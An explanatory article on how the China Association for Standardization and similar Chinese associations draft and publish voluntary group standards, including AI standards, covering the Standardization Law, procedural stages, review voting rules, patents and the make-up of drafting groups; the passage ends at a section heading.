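# Who drafts the China Association for Standardization's AI group standards, and how

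## What a T/CAS standard is

The China Association for Standardization (中国标准化协会, hereafter "the Association") is a national membership body that publishes technical standards, some of them on artificial intelligence, with numbers beginning T/CAS. Chinese law classes them as group standards (团体标准), which are voluntary standards that an association, learned society or industry alliance issues in its own name, without needing a ministry's approval. Translators also call them "association standards" or "community standards".

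China Science and Technology Network 中国科技网 (2026) reported in *从“指南”到“规范” 新国标为团体标准化工作提出明确要求* that there were more than 131,000 group standards by the end of August 2026, from a pool of 8,048 registered organisations. A T/CAS number on a standard's cover identifies the publisher, and the law determines what else the number means.

### Its place among Chinese standards

*The Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* is the governing statute. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress rewrote it in 2017, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2018. The law classifies standards mainly by who issues them, and only national standards can be mandatory.

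| Kind | Who issues it | Must firms follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| National, mandatory | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Yes |
| National, recommended | The State Council's standardisation department | No, though the state encourages it |
| Sector | A ministry, for its own industry, where no recommended national standard exists | No |
| Local | Provincial standards authorities, and city ones with provincial permission | No |
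| Group | Societies, associations, chambers of commerce, federations, industry alliances | No |
| Company | A firm, alone or with other firms | Only a firm that declares it |

Recommended national standards and group standards are both voluntary for companies, but they are developed differently. For a recommended standard, Article 16 requires a broadly representative committee of interested parties to do the drafting and the technical review. Article 18 sets looser requirements for associations. They must work openly and fairly, share the relevant information with participants, reflect those participants' common needs, and arrange investigation and experiments on the content. Each association decides how to meet these requirements, including its rules on comment and voting.

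A group standard may not ask for less than a mandatory national standard does on the same point, and nobody may use a standard to shut out competitors. The state encourages group standards that are stricter than recommended standards and, under Article 20, supports group standards that use home-grown technology in strategic emerging industries. If a group standard asks for less than a mandatory national standard and the association does not correct it when told to, a provincial or national authority can void it.

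The national market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, can void group standards. In November 2026 it voided T/CAPMA 9—2025, a livestock-products association's standard for trading 绵羊绒, roughly "sheep cashmere". Li Jingjing 李晶晶 (2026), in *市场监管总局依法废止《绵羊绒交易技术规范》团体标准*, reported that the association's definition of the term conflicted with national standards and that its procedure was also at fault. Although no law required anyone to follow the standard, some sellers had misled shoppers by using it in advertising to pass off combed sheep's wool as something finer.

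### What "voluntary" means once someone cites it

Under Article 18, the association's members can agree among themselves to adopt a group standard, or outsiders can adopt it voluntarily on the association's terms.

A T/CAS standard becomes binding on a company that adopts it. Article 27 requires companies to publish the numbers and names of the standards they apply, including group standards, and their products must then meet the technical requirements in those standards. A company that declares a T/CAS standard for its chatbot and ships a product that falls short faces civil liability under Article 36. Breaching a mandatory standard has much heavier consequences. The law bans the sale of the product and provides for official penalties, an entry in the company's credit record and, if the breach amounts to a crime, prosecution.

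Contracts work in a similar way. If a hospital and a software supplier write a T/CAS number into their agreement, the supplier must conform to that standard because it agreed to, but the agreement doesn't bind rival suppliers. Requiring a standard in a tender puts more pressure on suppliers, because although they don't have to bid, any that want the work must comply. The ban on excluding competitors matters most in tenders, since a careless or biased buyer could pick a standard that only one bidder's product meets.

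When a regulator cites a group standard in a binding rule, firms have to obey the rule. The standard itself stays a group standard unless the state later adopts it as a national one. (The Standardization Law has no article on tenders or on rules that cite group standards, so these two cases are inferences from its general scheme.)

Group standards are not automatically cited, either. In pilot projects that began in 2015, associations found that companies, government offices and testing bodies seldom accepted them. The Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance 团体标准化发展联盟 (2017), a league of standard-setting associations, listed this first among the problems its founders shared.

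### Why legislators let associations in

Before the reform, the state set most standards itself. The State Council 国务院 (2015) counted about 100,000 national, sector and local standards, but reported that some were outdated and that there were gaps, with too few standards for services and modern farming. Its reform plan shaped the new law.

Tian Shihong 田世宏 (2017), in *关于《中华人民共和国标准化法（修订草案）》的说明*, put the draft to legislators that April as head of the Standardization Administration of China, the state's standards office. He found four faults in the old law, which dated from 1989:

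- It covered little beyond industrial products, construction and the environment.
- Too many authorities issued mandatory standards, which overlapped and contradicted one another.
- The government led too many standards and restricted associations and companies too tightly, so supply fell short.
- The machinery for managing standards was weak, above all for supervision after publication.

Tian's remedy for the third fault was group standards. He argued from supply and market demand, and did not claim that associations write better standards than ministries do.

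Tian's draft allowed any lawfully established social organisation to make group standards. Local governments, ministries, firms and experts wanted the law to give associations more encouragement but also impose some discipline. In August 2017 the legislature's Law Committee proposed the wording that became Article 18, which includes duties of openness and fairness. The draft had also listed group and company standards alongside "mandatory" and "recommended" ones. Critics said this mixed sorting by issuer with sorting by legal force, and the committee chose to sort by issuer. The legislature passed the law that November by 148 votes to 1, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*.

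SESEC, the European standards bodies' expert office in China, describes the result in *Standards and legislation in China* as a "dual supply" of government and market standards. The description is accurate but incomplete, because the market standards were subject to official rules from the start. In December 2017, three government bodies issued trial regulations on association standards. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, noted that every organisation developing such standards had to obey them. The association must therefore follow these rules, although its own standards bind only those who adopt them. ANSI worried that vague clauses would allow interference and hold back market-driven work.

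By 2026, group standards outnumbered all the government standards the State Council had counted in 2015, and officials complained that quality had not kept up. Li Jingjing 李晶晶 (2026), in *团体标准有新规！《团体标准化 良好行为规范》国标发布*, repeated the official criticism that some group standards are produced quickly and in large numbers but are unpolished and not good. China Science and Technology Network reported that the market regulator voided 6,671 group standards in a clean-up across five provinces and municipalities in the first half of the year. A new national standard on good practice for issuing organisations takes effect on 1 January 2027.

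### The Association as an organisation

The Association is much older than the legal category of group standards, in which it now publishes. The evidence for its founding date is thin. Wikipedia's *中国标准化协会* gives September 1978, or possibly March. The Social Organization Standardization Development Alliance describes the Association as a national, academic, non-profit body of individuals and organisations that work on standards. In 2017 it had two supervisors, the China Association for Science and Technology and the state's quality-inspection administration. The latter was merged in 2018 into the new market regulator, which now heads the standards system, according to *PRC Standards System*, a guide on ANSI's Standards Portal. The Association's president in 2023 was Yu Xinli, according to China Standardization (2023), a magazine that the Association co-hosts with a state research institute.

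The China Association for Standardization began issuing group standards in 2001, on the instructions of the Standardization Administration, before the law provided for them. In 2014 it joined a pilot under the China Association for Science and Technology, and in 2015 it led the 39 organisations in the government's pilot. The alliance's document calls it a leader of the field, which is close to self-praise because the Association drafted the plan for the alliance and runs its secretariat. But the dates are specific enough to be useful, and they show that the Association is closer to the state than the phrase "market standard" suggests.

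The Association also runs the secretariats of several national technical committees and has branches, some of which are fairly loose arrangements. For example, the commercial arm of China's trade-promotion council, an outside body, applied to create the Trade in Services Branch (中国标准化协会服务贸易分会). The Association approved the application in 2017 and let the applicant lead the preparations, and more than 60 organisations joined as co-founders. A unit that carries the Association's name may therefore in practice be another organisation's project. Neither the branch's account nor the alliance's mentions a unit for AI, and it is unclear which committee or branch, if any, is responsible for the Association's AI standards.

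### The number and the national platform

A T/CAS number consists of T for "group" (团体, *tuanti*), CAS for the Association, a serial number and a year. Other associations use the same pattern with their own codes. The instrument makers' association 中国仪器仪表行业协会 (2020) uses T/CIMA, and its rules let a joint standard carry two associations' codes.

The year in a group standard's number may not be the year it was released. A mobile-communications federation released three AI standards on 12 August 2026 with numbers ending in 2025 (T/ZGCMCA 028 to 030), according to a press release on the portal 中华网 (2026), *三项AI团体标准正式发布，北京新场景科技评估中心作为参编起草单位参与标准研制*.

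Associations post their standards and internal rules on the National Group Standards Information Platform (the "national platform"). The law encourages this but does not require it. Tian's draft would have required companies to publish their own standards through one official site. Firms and ministries objected, and the Law Committee changed the requirement to encouragement and extended the self-declaration system to group standards.

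Local regulators can ask for more. Shenzhen's market regulator 深圳市市场监督管理局 scores standard-setting associations in *团体标准组织综合绩效评价指标体系*, and it treats having a decision-making body and a coordinating body as basic conditions. As proof, it requires governance documents that anyone can read on the national platform. For example, the rules posted there by an industrial archives society 中国机械电子兵器船舶工业档案学会 describe its standards as voluntary and reserve the copyright to the society. These documents are the associations' own accounts of themselves, and a standard's entry on the platform doesn't show that an official has examined it.

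The code is also the quickest way to tell the Association from similarly named bodies. "CAS" is also the usual abbreviation for the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research institution that does not issue T/CAS standards. The same 2023 issue of China Standardization uses "CAS" for the Association and later mentions an academician of the Academy. The China Electronics Standardization Association is a separate body that publishes under T/CESA. The China Communications Standards Association, which works on telecoms, is listed alongside the Association as a founder of the alliance. The China Association for Engineering Construction Standardization covers construction.

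### A "first" standard for AI images

On 21 January 2026, a group standard on AI-generated images came out in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south of the capital. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Group Standard for AI Image Generation Released in Beijing* (2026) presents it as the country's first group standard on generating and using such images, with criteria for technical security, data compliance, content ethics and image quality. A newspaper could easily shorten that description to "China's first AI standard", which would be a broader claim.

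The short version is false. China issued more than 40 national AI standards between the start of 2025 and June 2026, including a series on large models, as TMTPost 钛媒体 reported in *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准*. The longer version may well be true, but the announcement is the only evidence for it.

Article 18 gives no legal priority to the first association to issue a standard, so another could publish a rival image standard the following week. Companies that make image generators acquired no new duty in January 2026, but a company takes on a duty if it declares that it follows the standard or signs a contract citing it. The item on the city government's website does not change the standard's legal status. Standards authorities issue local standards under Article 13, and the city took the item from "This is Daxing", a WeChat account named after a Beijing district.

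The announcement doesn't give the standard's issuing association, number or drafting units (the organisations that a standard's foreword credits with writing it), so there is no basis for calling it a T/CAS standard. Without a number, readers cannot look it up by code on the national platform or check who wrote it.

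## How a proposal becomes a published standard

A standard with a T/CAS number has records of how it was made. Chinese rules divide the making of a group standard into nine stages: proposal, project approval, drafting, comment, technical review, approval, numbering, publication and re-examination. A learned society for health data, 中国卫生信息与健康医疗大数据学会, lists the same nine in its own rules. Other associations divide the work differently. The quality-inspection association 中国质量检验协会 has eight stages, and a project must pass each stage before entering the next.

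According to *标准化基础*, a textbook from Tsinghua University Press, a document counts as a standard only if its makers followed a set procedure and reached consensus.

### Where the rules come from

Every association must follow the Regulations on group standards (团体标准管理规定), which the Standardization Administration and the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued together in January 2019 to replace the 2017 trial version. ANSI's *China Releases Finalized Version of Management Regulation for Association Standards* (2019) dates them to 9 January, while SESEC dates them to 18 January. The Regulations set only a few procedural rules. The comment period is normally at least 30 days. Technical review should aim for consensus, and if the reviewers vote, three quarters of those attending must agree. Drafters and experts from their organisations may not vote. In February 2022 the Standardization Administration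 added policy guidance on quality. SESEC (2022) translated this guidance in full, and associations such as the archives society cite it alongside the Regulations.

GB/T 20004, a recommended national standard on good practice for associations, gives much more detail. It began as a guideline in 2016, and a part on evaluation was added in 2018. A draft revision of May 2026, translated in SESEC's *Association Standardization* (2026), merges the two parts and turns the guideline into a code, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The final version may differ from the draft. The China Association for Standardization is one of the organisations drafting the code, and others will judge the association against it.

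The Association's procedural rules are hard to find in public, so the best evidence of its practice comes from a medical guideline for diagnosing a traditional-medicine pattern in patients with high blood pressure. The guideline's drafting explanation, posted on the national platform in February 2025, gives dates for each stage up to public comment. It contains no voting threshold and no rule on who may propose a standard, both of which the procedural rules would settle.

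Under the May 2026 draft of GB/T 20004, a project runs as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | What results | What can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members apply, and the association's technical body screens | Project proposal | Too few backers |
| Project approval | An expert meeting, then the decision-making body | Project plan with a plan number | Rejection by the experts, or a lost vote |
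| Drafting | Working group | Draft for comment, drafting explanation | No set test |
| Comment | Technical body collects, working group responds | Draft for review, table of comments and responses | No set test |
| Technical review | An expert panel | Signed minutes, then a draft for approval | Rejection, and termination if the parties can't agree |
| Approval | Decision-making body | Decision to publish | Incomplete papers, or a lost vote |
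| Numbering and publication | Administrative body | Numbered standard, public notice | No set test |
| Re-examination | Technical body recommends, decision-making body confirms | Decision to keep, revise or abolish | Abolition |

The decision-making body may be the association's council, its secretariat or a special committee.

### Proposal and project approval

Associations have different rules on who may start a project. The archives society accepts applications from any organisation or person, but at least three parties must apply jointly and name a lead unit and a contact person, who deals with the secretariat throughout the project. The rules of 中国智能交通协会, the association for intelligent transport, allow applications from its internal departments, branches and member organisations. The GB/T 20004 draft, in SESEC's translation, requires "more than three members" to back a proposal and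 recommends a mix of producers, universities, users and testing bodies.

The draft then calls for an approval meeting of at least five experts, none of them drafters or from the drafters' organisations. They check that the subject lies within the association's registered business and that the content is lawful, fair to competitors and technically feasible. They also check that no more than 30% of the core technical requirements duplicate existing standards, excluding openly cited passages. If the experts agree, the decision-making body votes. An association that refuses a project has to give its reasons.

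In the hypertension project, a research institute of the China Academy of Chinese Medical Sciences applied to the Association in November 2022 and received approval on 21 December, with the plan number [2022]482. A plan number identifies the project, and the T/CAS number is assigned only at the end. The institute had already written an initial draft.

In 2026, Shanghai's AI industry association followed the same process for a standard for grading the abilities of AI agents. A local company, Shanghai Kupas Technology (上海库帕思科技), led the project. According to the association's drafting explanation, the company assembled a drafting group, surveyed existing standards and research, settled the framework and core technical elements, and wrote a draft. After the draft was finished, the project team applied and defended the proposal before experts. The association approved the project and announced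 it publicly, and a working group revised the text in response to the experts' comments.

So drafting often starts before the stage called "drafting". The GB/T 20004 draft has the approval experts examine a draft text, which means one must already exist by then. This is sensible for quality control, because a concrete text is easier to reject than an idea, but it also gives the proposer a head start. The draft code requires an association to circulate an approved plan to all its members so that they can join the work, but by then someone has already chosen the scope and the main tests. Members who join at that point and want a different approach have to argue against a text that is already written.

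### Drafting and public comment

After approval, the Association's hypertension project set up a working group and an expert group. The working group drew on 421 published studies, two rounds of questionnaires to 30 experts, and records of 453 patients to select 14 diagnostic signs and give each a score. It then tried the draft on new patients, and the results matched the joint diagnosis of two senior doctors in about 92% of cases. Experts discussed the draft in June 2024, and the group revised it for six more months before submitting a draft for comment, about two years after the application.

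Few group standards have probably gone through a clinical trial or its equivalent, and the 2019 Regulations don't require one. The GB/T 20004 draft does require the working group to analyse, test and verify its technical indicators, and reviewers later check whether this was done reliably. For a standard that grades AI agents, the natural equivalent of a trial would be to run the proposed tests on several agents and see whether the grades match what users find.

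The draft for comment goes out with its drafting explanation, which lets an outsider see where a requirement came from. The Standardization Law requires broad consultation on every kind of standard. The GB/T 20004 draft keeps the 30-day norm and specifies where associations must ask: among all members and on the national platform. It also recommends wider channels such as websites and social-media accounts. (The wording is untidy here. One clause makes consultation on the platform compulsory, and another, two paragraphs later, calls it advisable.)

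The working group must then deal with the comments it receives, but it can refuse a suggested change. It records each comment and its response in a table, which the reviewers use to judge whether the group handled the comments properly.

### Patents

If a company helps draft a standard for testing voice assistants and includes a test method it holds a patent on, every rival that adopts the standard needs the company's permission to run the test. The 2019 Regulations therefore require associations to disclose patents that a standard depends on and to obtain a licensing statement from the holder.

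The GB/T 20004 draft requires an association's patent policy to state who must disclose patent information, what they must disclose and by when. It also asks patent holders to commit voluntarily to licensing on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, meaning that any firm can get a licence at a reasonable price and on terms no worse than its rivals get. The commitment must still apply if the patent is sold. If a holder refuses, the drafters should keep the patented method out of the standard as far as possible and otherwise look for an alternative. Associations should publish the patent information on the national platform.

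Patent disclosure depends on people coming forward. On its cover, the GB/T 20004 draft asks commenters to send in any relevant patents they know of, and in its foreword it disclaims responsibility for finding them. The hypertension project's explanation has a one-sentence entry on patents, which states that the standard involves none and doesn't describe a search. Such a system could miss a patent that nobody involved knew about or that its owner preferred not to mention.

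### Consensus and the three-quarters vote

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the international vocabulary for standards work on which China's is modelled, defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also include an effort to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. Guide 2 adds that consensus need not imply unanimity.

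Suppose twelve people are reviewing a standard for medical chatbots. If two of them dislike the wording but let it go, there is consensus without unanimity. If eleven are satisfied but the only hospital representative keeps objecting that the safety test is unsound, there is an overwhelming majority but arguably no consensus, because hospitals are an important interest and the objection is substantial. Unlike a majority, which is only a matter of numbers, consensus depends on who is objecting, to what, and whether anyone has tried to answer them.

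Under the 2019 Regulations, technical reviewers should decide by consensus if possible, but they can vote if they don't reach it. A standard passes with three quarters of the vote, so if twelve reviewers attend and all are entitled to vote, nine can approve it even if the other three vote against.

If two of the twelve work for a drafting unit, they cannot vote, which leaves ten voters. The rule measures agreement against the number attending, and it is unclear whether that number still includes the two.

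| Panel of twelve | Counted against | Votes needed | Voters who can withhold agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may vote | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Two barred and left out of the total | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Two barred but still in the total | 12 | 9 | 1 |

A vote of eight to two passes if the members barred from voting are left out of the count, and fails if they are included. Leaving them out seems better. If they were counted, a drafter's attendance would have the effect of a vote against the drafter's own text, and a drafting unit could help its project by keeping its staff away from the meeting. But the words "those attending" fit the count that includes them, and an association would do well to settle this in its own rules before a close vote.

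Abstentions raise a similar difficulty. Since the total is the number attending, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. It is also unclear whom "their organisations" covers. A drafter's colleague can't vote, but an expert from the drafter's parent company, or from a university laboratory that the drafter's firm funds, might be able to. The ban on voting also doesn't stop anyone from speaking, and a drafter who knows the text better than anyone else present may sway the panel without a vote.

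The GB/T 20004 draft addresses part of this by excluding drafters and their organisations' experts from technical review. The review panel should have an odd number of members, with at least seven. The draft sets no threshold for the panel's decision, so the 2019 three-quarters rule still applies whenever reviewers vote. A panel of seven would need six votes.

A project that fails can come back after revision. If the parties still can't agree, the drafters may apply to end it.

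### Approval, publication and re-examination

Under the GB/T 20004 draft, the association's decision-making body votes once when a project starts and again before publication. In principle, at least three quarters of the body must take part, and three quarters of those votes must be in favour. In a body of twelve, nine members are enough for a valid vote, and seven of those nine, or 58% of the full membership, can approve the standard.

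These voting clauses don't repeat the review panel's ban on staff from drafters' organisations. A firm with a seat on an association's council could keep its staff off the panel, as the draft requires, and still vote on its own standard at the end, unless the association's rules prevent it. This final vote matters less than the opening vote, which decides which projects go ahead. By the end, the technical argument should be over, and the voting body mainly checks that the papers are complete and in order.

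An approved standard gets a number, and the association announces it. The draft requires basic information about the standard to appear on the national platform but only recommends publishing the full text there. Readers may therefore find a standard's title and number but be unable to read its requirements.

The association should generally re-examine a standard within three years. It checks, among other things, whether the technical indicators are still up to date and whether the standard now duplicates a national one, then confirms, revises or abolishes it. Three years is a long time for language models, so an association working in this field would need to re-examine its standards much sooner.

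### Who comments, and who picks the reviewers

A sceptic would say that the association could do all this correctly without any outsider influencing the text. Thirty days is a short time to notice a draft on a platform that carries thousands of standards, and a small company or a patients' group has little reason to watch the platform. The association, which has already approved the project, then chooses the reviewers, usually from its own pool of experts.

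Figures on how many outsiders comment on T/CAS drafts would help to test this, but the Association's hypertension papers don't include them. The drafting explanation accompanied the draft for comment, so its statement that the standard produced no major disagreements predates any public response. Each page also has a watermark that marks it as internal discussion material and forbids unauthorised use, although the document invites outside opinion.

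The process has safeguards. Drafters can't vote in review, and under the new code they would not sit on the panel. Every expert present has to sign the minutes, which include the ballots. Under the Standardization Administration's 2024 scheme for scoring associations, which Shenzhen's market regulator has posted online, associations are expected to form their decision-making bodies openly and fairly and to set up technical bodies that represent a broad range of interests. The GB/T 20004 draft also lets members and other interested parties appeal if an association breaks its procedure or harms fair competition.

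These safeguards do more to stop a drafter from approving its own text than to stop an association from picking agreeable reviewers. The draft code requires a pool of qualified experts but has no rule for choosing a panel from it. The association must keep the table of comments and responses on file, but the clauses on public comment don't require it to publish the table, so a commenter may never learn why the drafters rejected a suggestion. Appeals go to the association, although staff with a direct interest must stand aside.

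## Who sits in the drafting groups

An association usually picks a standard's reviewers from its own pool of experts, but the people who write the text come from organisations that asked to take part or accepted an invitation. The Association lets any organisation or individual in China propose a T/CAS standard and join the work on it, according to the preface to T/CAS 979—2024, a smart-home standard. (The preface also requires at least 75% of the experts and members at the review meeting to vote for a draft, a threshold that the hypertension papers leave out.) In principle, a consumer group or a two-person start-up could join. The lists of drafters give some idea of who joins in practice.

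### Six roles

| Role | What it does |
|---|---|
| Proposer (提出单位) | Suggests the standard and argues that the industry needs it |
| Lead drafting unit (牵头起草单位) | Runs the project and usually writes the first draft |
| Participating drafting unit (参编起草单位) | Supplies staff, text, data or comments |
| Individual drafter (起草人) | Writes and revises, normally as an employee of a drafting unit |
| Organising intermediary (组织编制单位) | Recruits drafters and arranges meetings; many projects have none |
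| Issuing association (发布单位) | Approves the project, oversees it and publishes the standard under its own code |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. According to the drafting explanation for Shanghai's standard on grading AI agents, the city's AI industry association proposed the standard, oversees it and is one of its drafters. Kupas Technology led the project, and the other named drafters are a second local technology company, a telecoms research institute and an industrial-internet innovation centre.

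The mobile-communications federation that released three AI standards in August 2026 had one of its committees, on blockchain and data, organise them. 中华网 reported that a different organisation led each standard: a national research centre for industrial information security, a Sichuan company belonging to a government-linked research group, and a software-testing centre.

### What a name in the foreword proves

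A name in the foreword shows that the association accepted an organisation or person as a drafter, but not how much they wrote. The foreword of T/CAS 979 lists 20 organisations and 33 people, without matching people to employers or describing anyone's task. The standard has about seven pages of rules and about twenty pages of tables, and a listed person may have written most of the rules or only checked a single table.

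The foreword doesn't mark a lead, either. Wangli Security (王力安防), a maker of locks and doors, is listed first and was probably the lead on T/CAS 979, but its position isn't proof, because documents from other associations differ in where they list the lead. *关于公布 2026年第五批团体标准制修订计划的通知* (2026), a plan from the China Electronics Standardization Association (中国电子工业标准化技术协会), has separate columns for the lead and the main drafters, and the lead comes first among the drafters in all sixteen projects. A data-annotation guide from the China Electronics Chamber of Commerce lists its drafters in roughly alphabetical order, with the lead at the very end.

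Organisations can also join late. Zhihe (智合), a company that organises standards projects, advertised for drafting units to work on a guide to running large AI models within a company's own systems. According to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Why China's First AI Large‑Model Private‑Deployment Standard Matters*, which survives as a republished summary, the draft was already complete while Zhihe was still confirming participants. If the summary is right, a company that answered the advertisement could become a drafting unit of a text others had written. Its comments might still improve the text, as an outsider's could during public comment, but unlike the outsider it would be named in the foreword.

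### The drafters of T/CAS 979

T/CAS 979 is the closest available case from the Association, though it isn't an AI standard in the narrow sense. The Association issued it on 28 November 2024 under the English title *Technology specification of intelligent home appliances scenarios projects* (智能家居场景工程技术规范). It covers the design, installation and servicing of homes whose appliances work together, so that unlocking the front door, for example, also switches on the lights. The AI is in the voice and gesture control, and in appliances such as a water heater that learns when a household needs hot water. The definitions come partly from T/CAS 579—2022, an earlier standard for grading how intelligent a smart home is.

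Nineteen of the twenty drafting units are manufacturers or technology companies, including the speech software developer AISpeech (思必驰). The other is a testing and certification company, 中家院（北京）检测认证. The list has no universities, industry alliances or property developers.

Parts of the content match the manufacturers' trades. A long annex describes what people might want in each room and which products would provide it, at a simple, an enhanced and a fully "smart" level. The annex has a table for window shading, and one of the drafters is Guangdong Chuangming Shading Technology. It has another for kitchens, and the drafters include Shenzhen Huowang, a maker of kitchen appliances. The overlap suggests that the manufacturers contributed knowledge of what their products can do and how people use them. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because any guide to smart homes would cover shading and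 kitchens.

Testing companies are good at turning a general aim into a requirement that a laboratory can check. T/CAS 979 requires a wireless device to respond within one second and a wired one within half a second, which a laboratory can test with a timer. It also requires that the network not drop out "often", which nobody can test without first agreeing on a number. There is no record of who wrote either clause, so we don't know whether the testing company contributed the response times.

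All this comes from one standard and may not hold for others. The Association's hypertension guideline came from a medical research institute and had quite different drafters, and a T/CAS standard on language models might too.

### Wider groups at other associations

The China Electronics Chamber of Commerce (中国电子商会) opened its guide to legal compliance in data annotation, 面向人工智能的数据标注合规指南, for comment in 2025. Data annotation means labelling text, images or recordings so that AI systems can learn from them. The guide has 28 drafting units in all. China Mobile Internet, a China Mobile company, is the lead, and Beijing Zhihe is the organiser.

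The organization named as lead is often not the one that started the project. According to the guide's drafting explanation, Zhihe proposed the guide in February 2025, launched the work in March and then recruited drafters. The drafting group met online on 2 April to settle the framework and divide up the writing. It finished a draft by the end of May, asked all the drafting units for comments in June, and met more than 50 company representatives, lawyers and academics in Beijing on 26 June. China Mobile Internet isn't linked to any particular task in this account, although it may have done a good deal that the account leaves out. Zhihe's Beijing and Shanghai companies are both drafters.

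A Shanghai draft of November 2025 on measuring the performance of AI agents (智能体评测指标与方法) has a different mix of drafters. Its drafting explanation lists ten organisations and refers to unnamed others. The Shanghai AI Innovation Center proposed the standard and is the main drafter.

| Type of drafting unit | T/CAS 979 | Data-annotation guide | Shanghai agent-evaluation draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and technology companies | 19 | 18 | 2 |
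| Universities and research institutes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Testing and certification bodies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Law firms | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Industry associations | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Organising intermediaries | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Users and others | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 | 10 named |

These counts are based on each organisation's name and main business, and some organisations could go in more than one row. For example, the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, which helped draft both the annotation guide and the Shanghai standard, is counted as a research institute but also tests security products. The "users and others" for the guide are a branch of a state power company, a logistics company and a data exchange.

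Drafting explanations seldom record which organisation supplied which clause, so what each type of organisation contributed is partly guesswork. The role of the three law firms is the easiest to explain, because the guide covers where companies may obtain data, how to protect personal information and how to audit the work. Lawyers can turn the relevant statutes into steps that a manager can follow, and the annotation companies know which of those steps are practical.

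Research institutes often bring experience of standards work as well as technical knowledge. In the China Electronics Standardization Association's August 2026 plan, one state standards institute (中国电子技术标准化研究院) leads seven of the sixteen projects. Two of the seven cover AI systems that question hospital outpatients before they see a doctor, and two Peking University hospitals are among the drafters of both. The hospitals can point out, for example, that patients describe symptoms in ways that a software company's test questions don't anticipate.

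Large customers sometimes do much of the technical work. For three projects on linking AI chips and servers, 中国电子工业标准化技术协会 (2025) listed China Mobile's research institute first among the main drafters, ahead of companies that make chips, servers and network equipment. A telecoms operator buys such equipment in bulk, so it has an obvious reason to want parts from different suppliers to work together. The Shanghai police's technology division, one of the drafters of the agent-evaluation standard, may also be there as a user, though its role isn't stated.

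### A drafting group with one company

In January 2025, an association that promotes Chinese participation in United Nations procurement (中国联合国采购促进会) had a draft standard on AI safety control systems (智能AI安全控制系统技术规范) out for comment. According to the drafting explanation, the company 中网华信科技 proposed the standard and was its only drafting unit.

The company and some unnamed experts set up a drafting group and did their research between 5 and 15 November 2024. They had a complete draft by 24 November, a short time for a standard that covers system architecture, data collection, algorithms, user experience and ethics. In the explanation, the group reported no major disagreements, as would be expected with a single drafting unit. It signed the explanation as the drafting group for "Name of Standard" (标准名称), a placeholder for the actual title.

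A text drafted by a single company would legally become a group standard as soon as the association published it, but it wouldn't have been written in the way the law envisages. Article 18 of the Standardization Law envisages associations bringing market players together to write standards jointly, and the Chongqing AI society's rules define a group standard in almost the same words.

The company could point to the technical guidance it received from outside experts and other companies. This would be stronger evidence of outside involvement if the explanation named those experts and companies, because readers could then check whether they were independent and agreed with the result. Some associations would have stopped the project much earlier. The archives society, for example, requires at least three joint applicants.

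A single organisation can reasonably write the first draft. The hypertension guideline started that way, but the institute then consulted experts and tested the result on patients. The AI safety draft reached public comment with no named contributor outside the company. At that point it was in substance a company standard, and only the comments and the technical review could change that.

Other drafts give even less information about their authors. A June 2025 draft on AI agents in finance, from a federation of industrial trade centres (全国城市工业品贸易中心联合会), leaves blank the names of the proposer, the drafting units and the individual drafters in its foreword. The federation may have meant to fill them in later, perhaps because it was still recruiting. A bank that wanted to comment couldn't tell whether the text came from a rival bank, a software supplier or someone else.

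### How organisations get a place

The most visible way into a drafting group is an open call. Zhihe sought drafters for the annotation guide from universities, research institutes, companies and professional firms across the country, and the organisers of the Shanghai agent-evaluation standard issued a call to the industry in January 2025. Zhihe's call for the annotation guide went out in the month before the framework meeting, so early recruits had a chance to influence the structure, but the call for the guide to private deployment of large models was still open when the draft was finished.

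An open call can still attract organisations that have worked together before. The summary of the deployment guide lists sixteen participants, six of which also drafted the annotation guide: a government electronics research institute, a Guangxi logistics company, the Third Research Institute, Ant Group and the two Zhihe companies. Ant Group clearly has expertise in both subjects. The logistics company may have some too, but its appearance on both lists suggests that knowing the organiser also helps.

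In other projects the lead chooses its partners. Kupas put together the group for Shanghai's agent-grading standard from research bodies, leading companies and standards organisations. This is quicker than advertising for partners and lets the company pick ones who know the subject, but it also lets the company leave out anyone likely to object.

Membership can also bring influence outside the individual drafting groups. The China Computer Federation's 2022 rules allow senior individual members, and corporate members above a certain grade, to apply for seats on the committee that manages all of its standards. The China Association for Standardization's preface doesn't make membership a condition of taking part in a T/CAS standard, although the Association's full management rules may add conditions.

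The preface doesn't mention a participation fee either, and the accounts of Zhihe's two calls don't mention money. Taking part may still cost money, because an organiser could quote a price to those who enquire or put it in a contract. Even without a fee, a drafting unit has to pay for its staff's time and travel, which is easier for Ant Group than for a small company.

### Who is absent

None of the three lists in the table includes a consumer organisation. The absence is most striking for T/CAS 979, which covers front-door cameras, bathroom sensors and medicine reminders for older people. Manufacturers know a lot about their customers but also have products to sell. A consumer group might have asked for a tighter limit on what a bathroom sensor records.

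The annotation guide has a similar gap. It covers the management of people who label data, but its listed drafters include no union or other workers' body. They also include no university, although Zhihe's call was open to universities. The lists don't show whether such organisations applied and were rejected, declined an invitation or never heard about the project.

The drafters include at least one foreign-owned company. Appen, an Australian data-annotation business, helped draft the annotation guide through its Shanghai company. The Association's rule would allow this, since it refers to organisations "in China" and doesn't mention ownership. None of the names on the T/CAS 979 list points to a foreign parent, but a company's name isn't a reliable guide to its ownership or size. The lists therefore don't show whether small firms are missing. Several of the drafters are little known, and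 some may well be small.

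## Why firms lead the drafting

A firm that leads a T/CAS standard pays its own staff to write a text that its competitors can also use. Three possible rewards are documented: public grants, business from assessments, and the chance that the text becomes a national standard. Two others, requirements that suit the firm's product and an advantage in tenders, are mostly inferred from how standards work. Firms rarely explain in public why they took on a project, so even the documented rewards show only that a firm could gain from drafting.

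### Requirements that suit the leader

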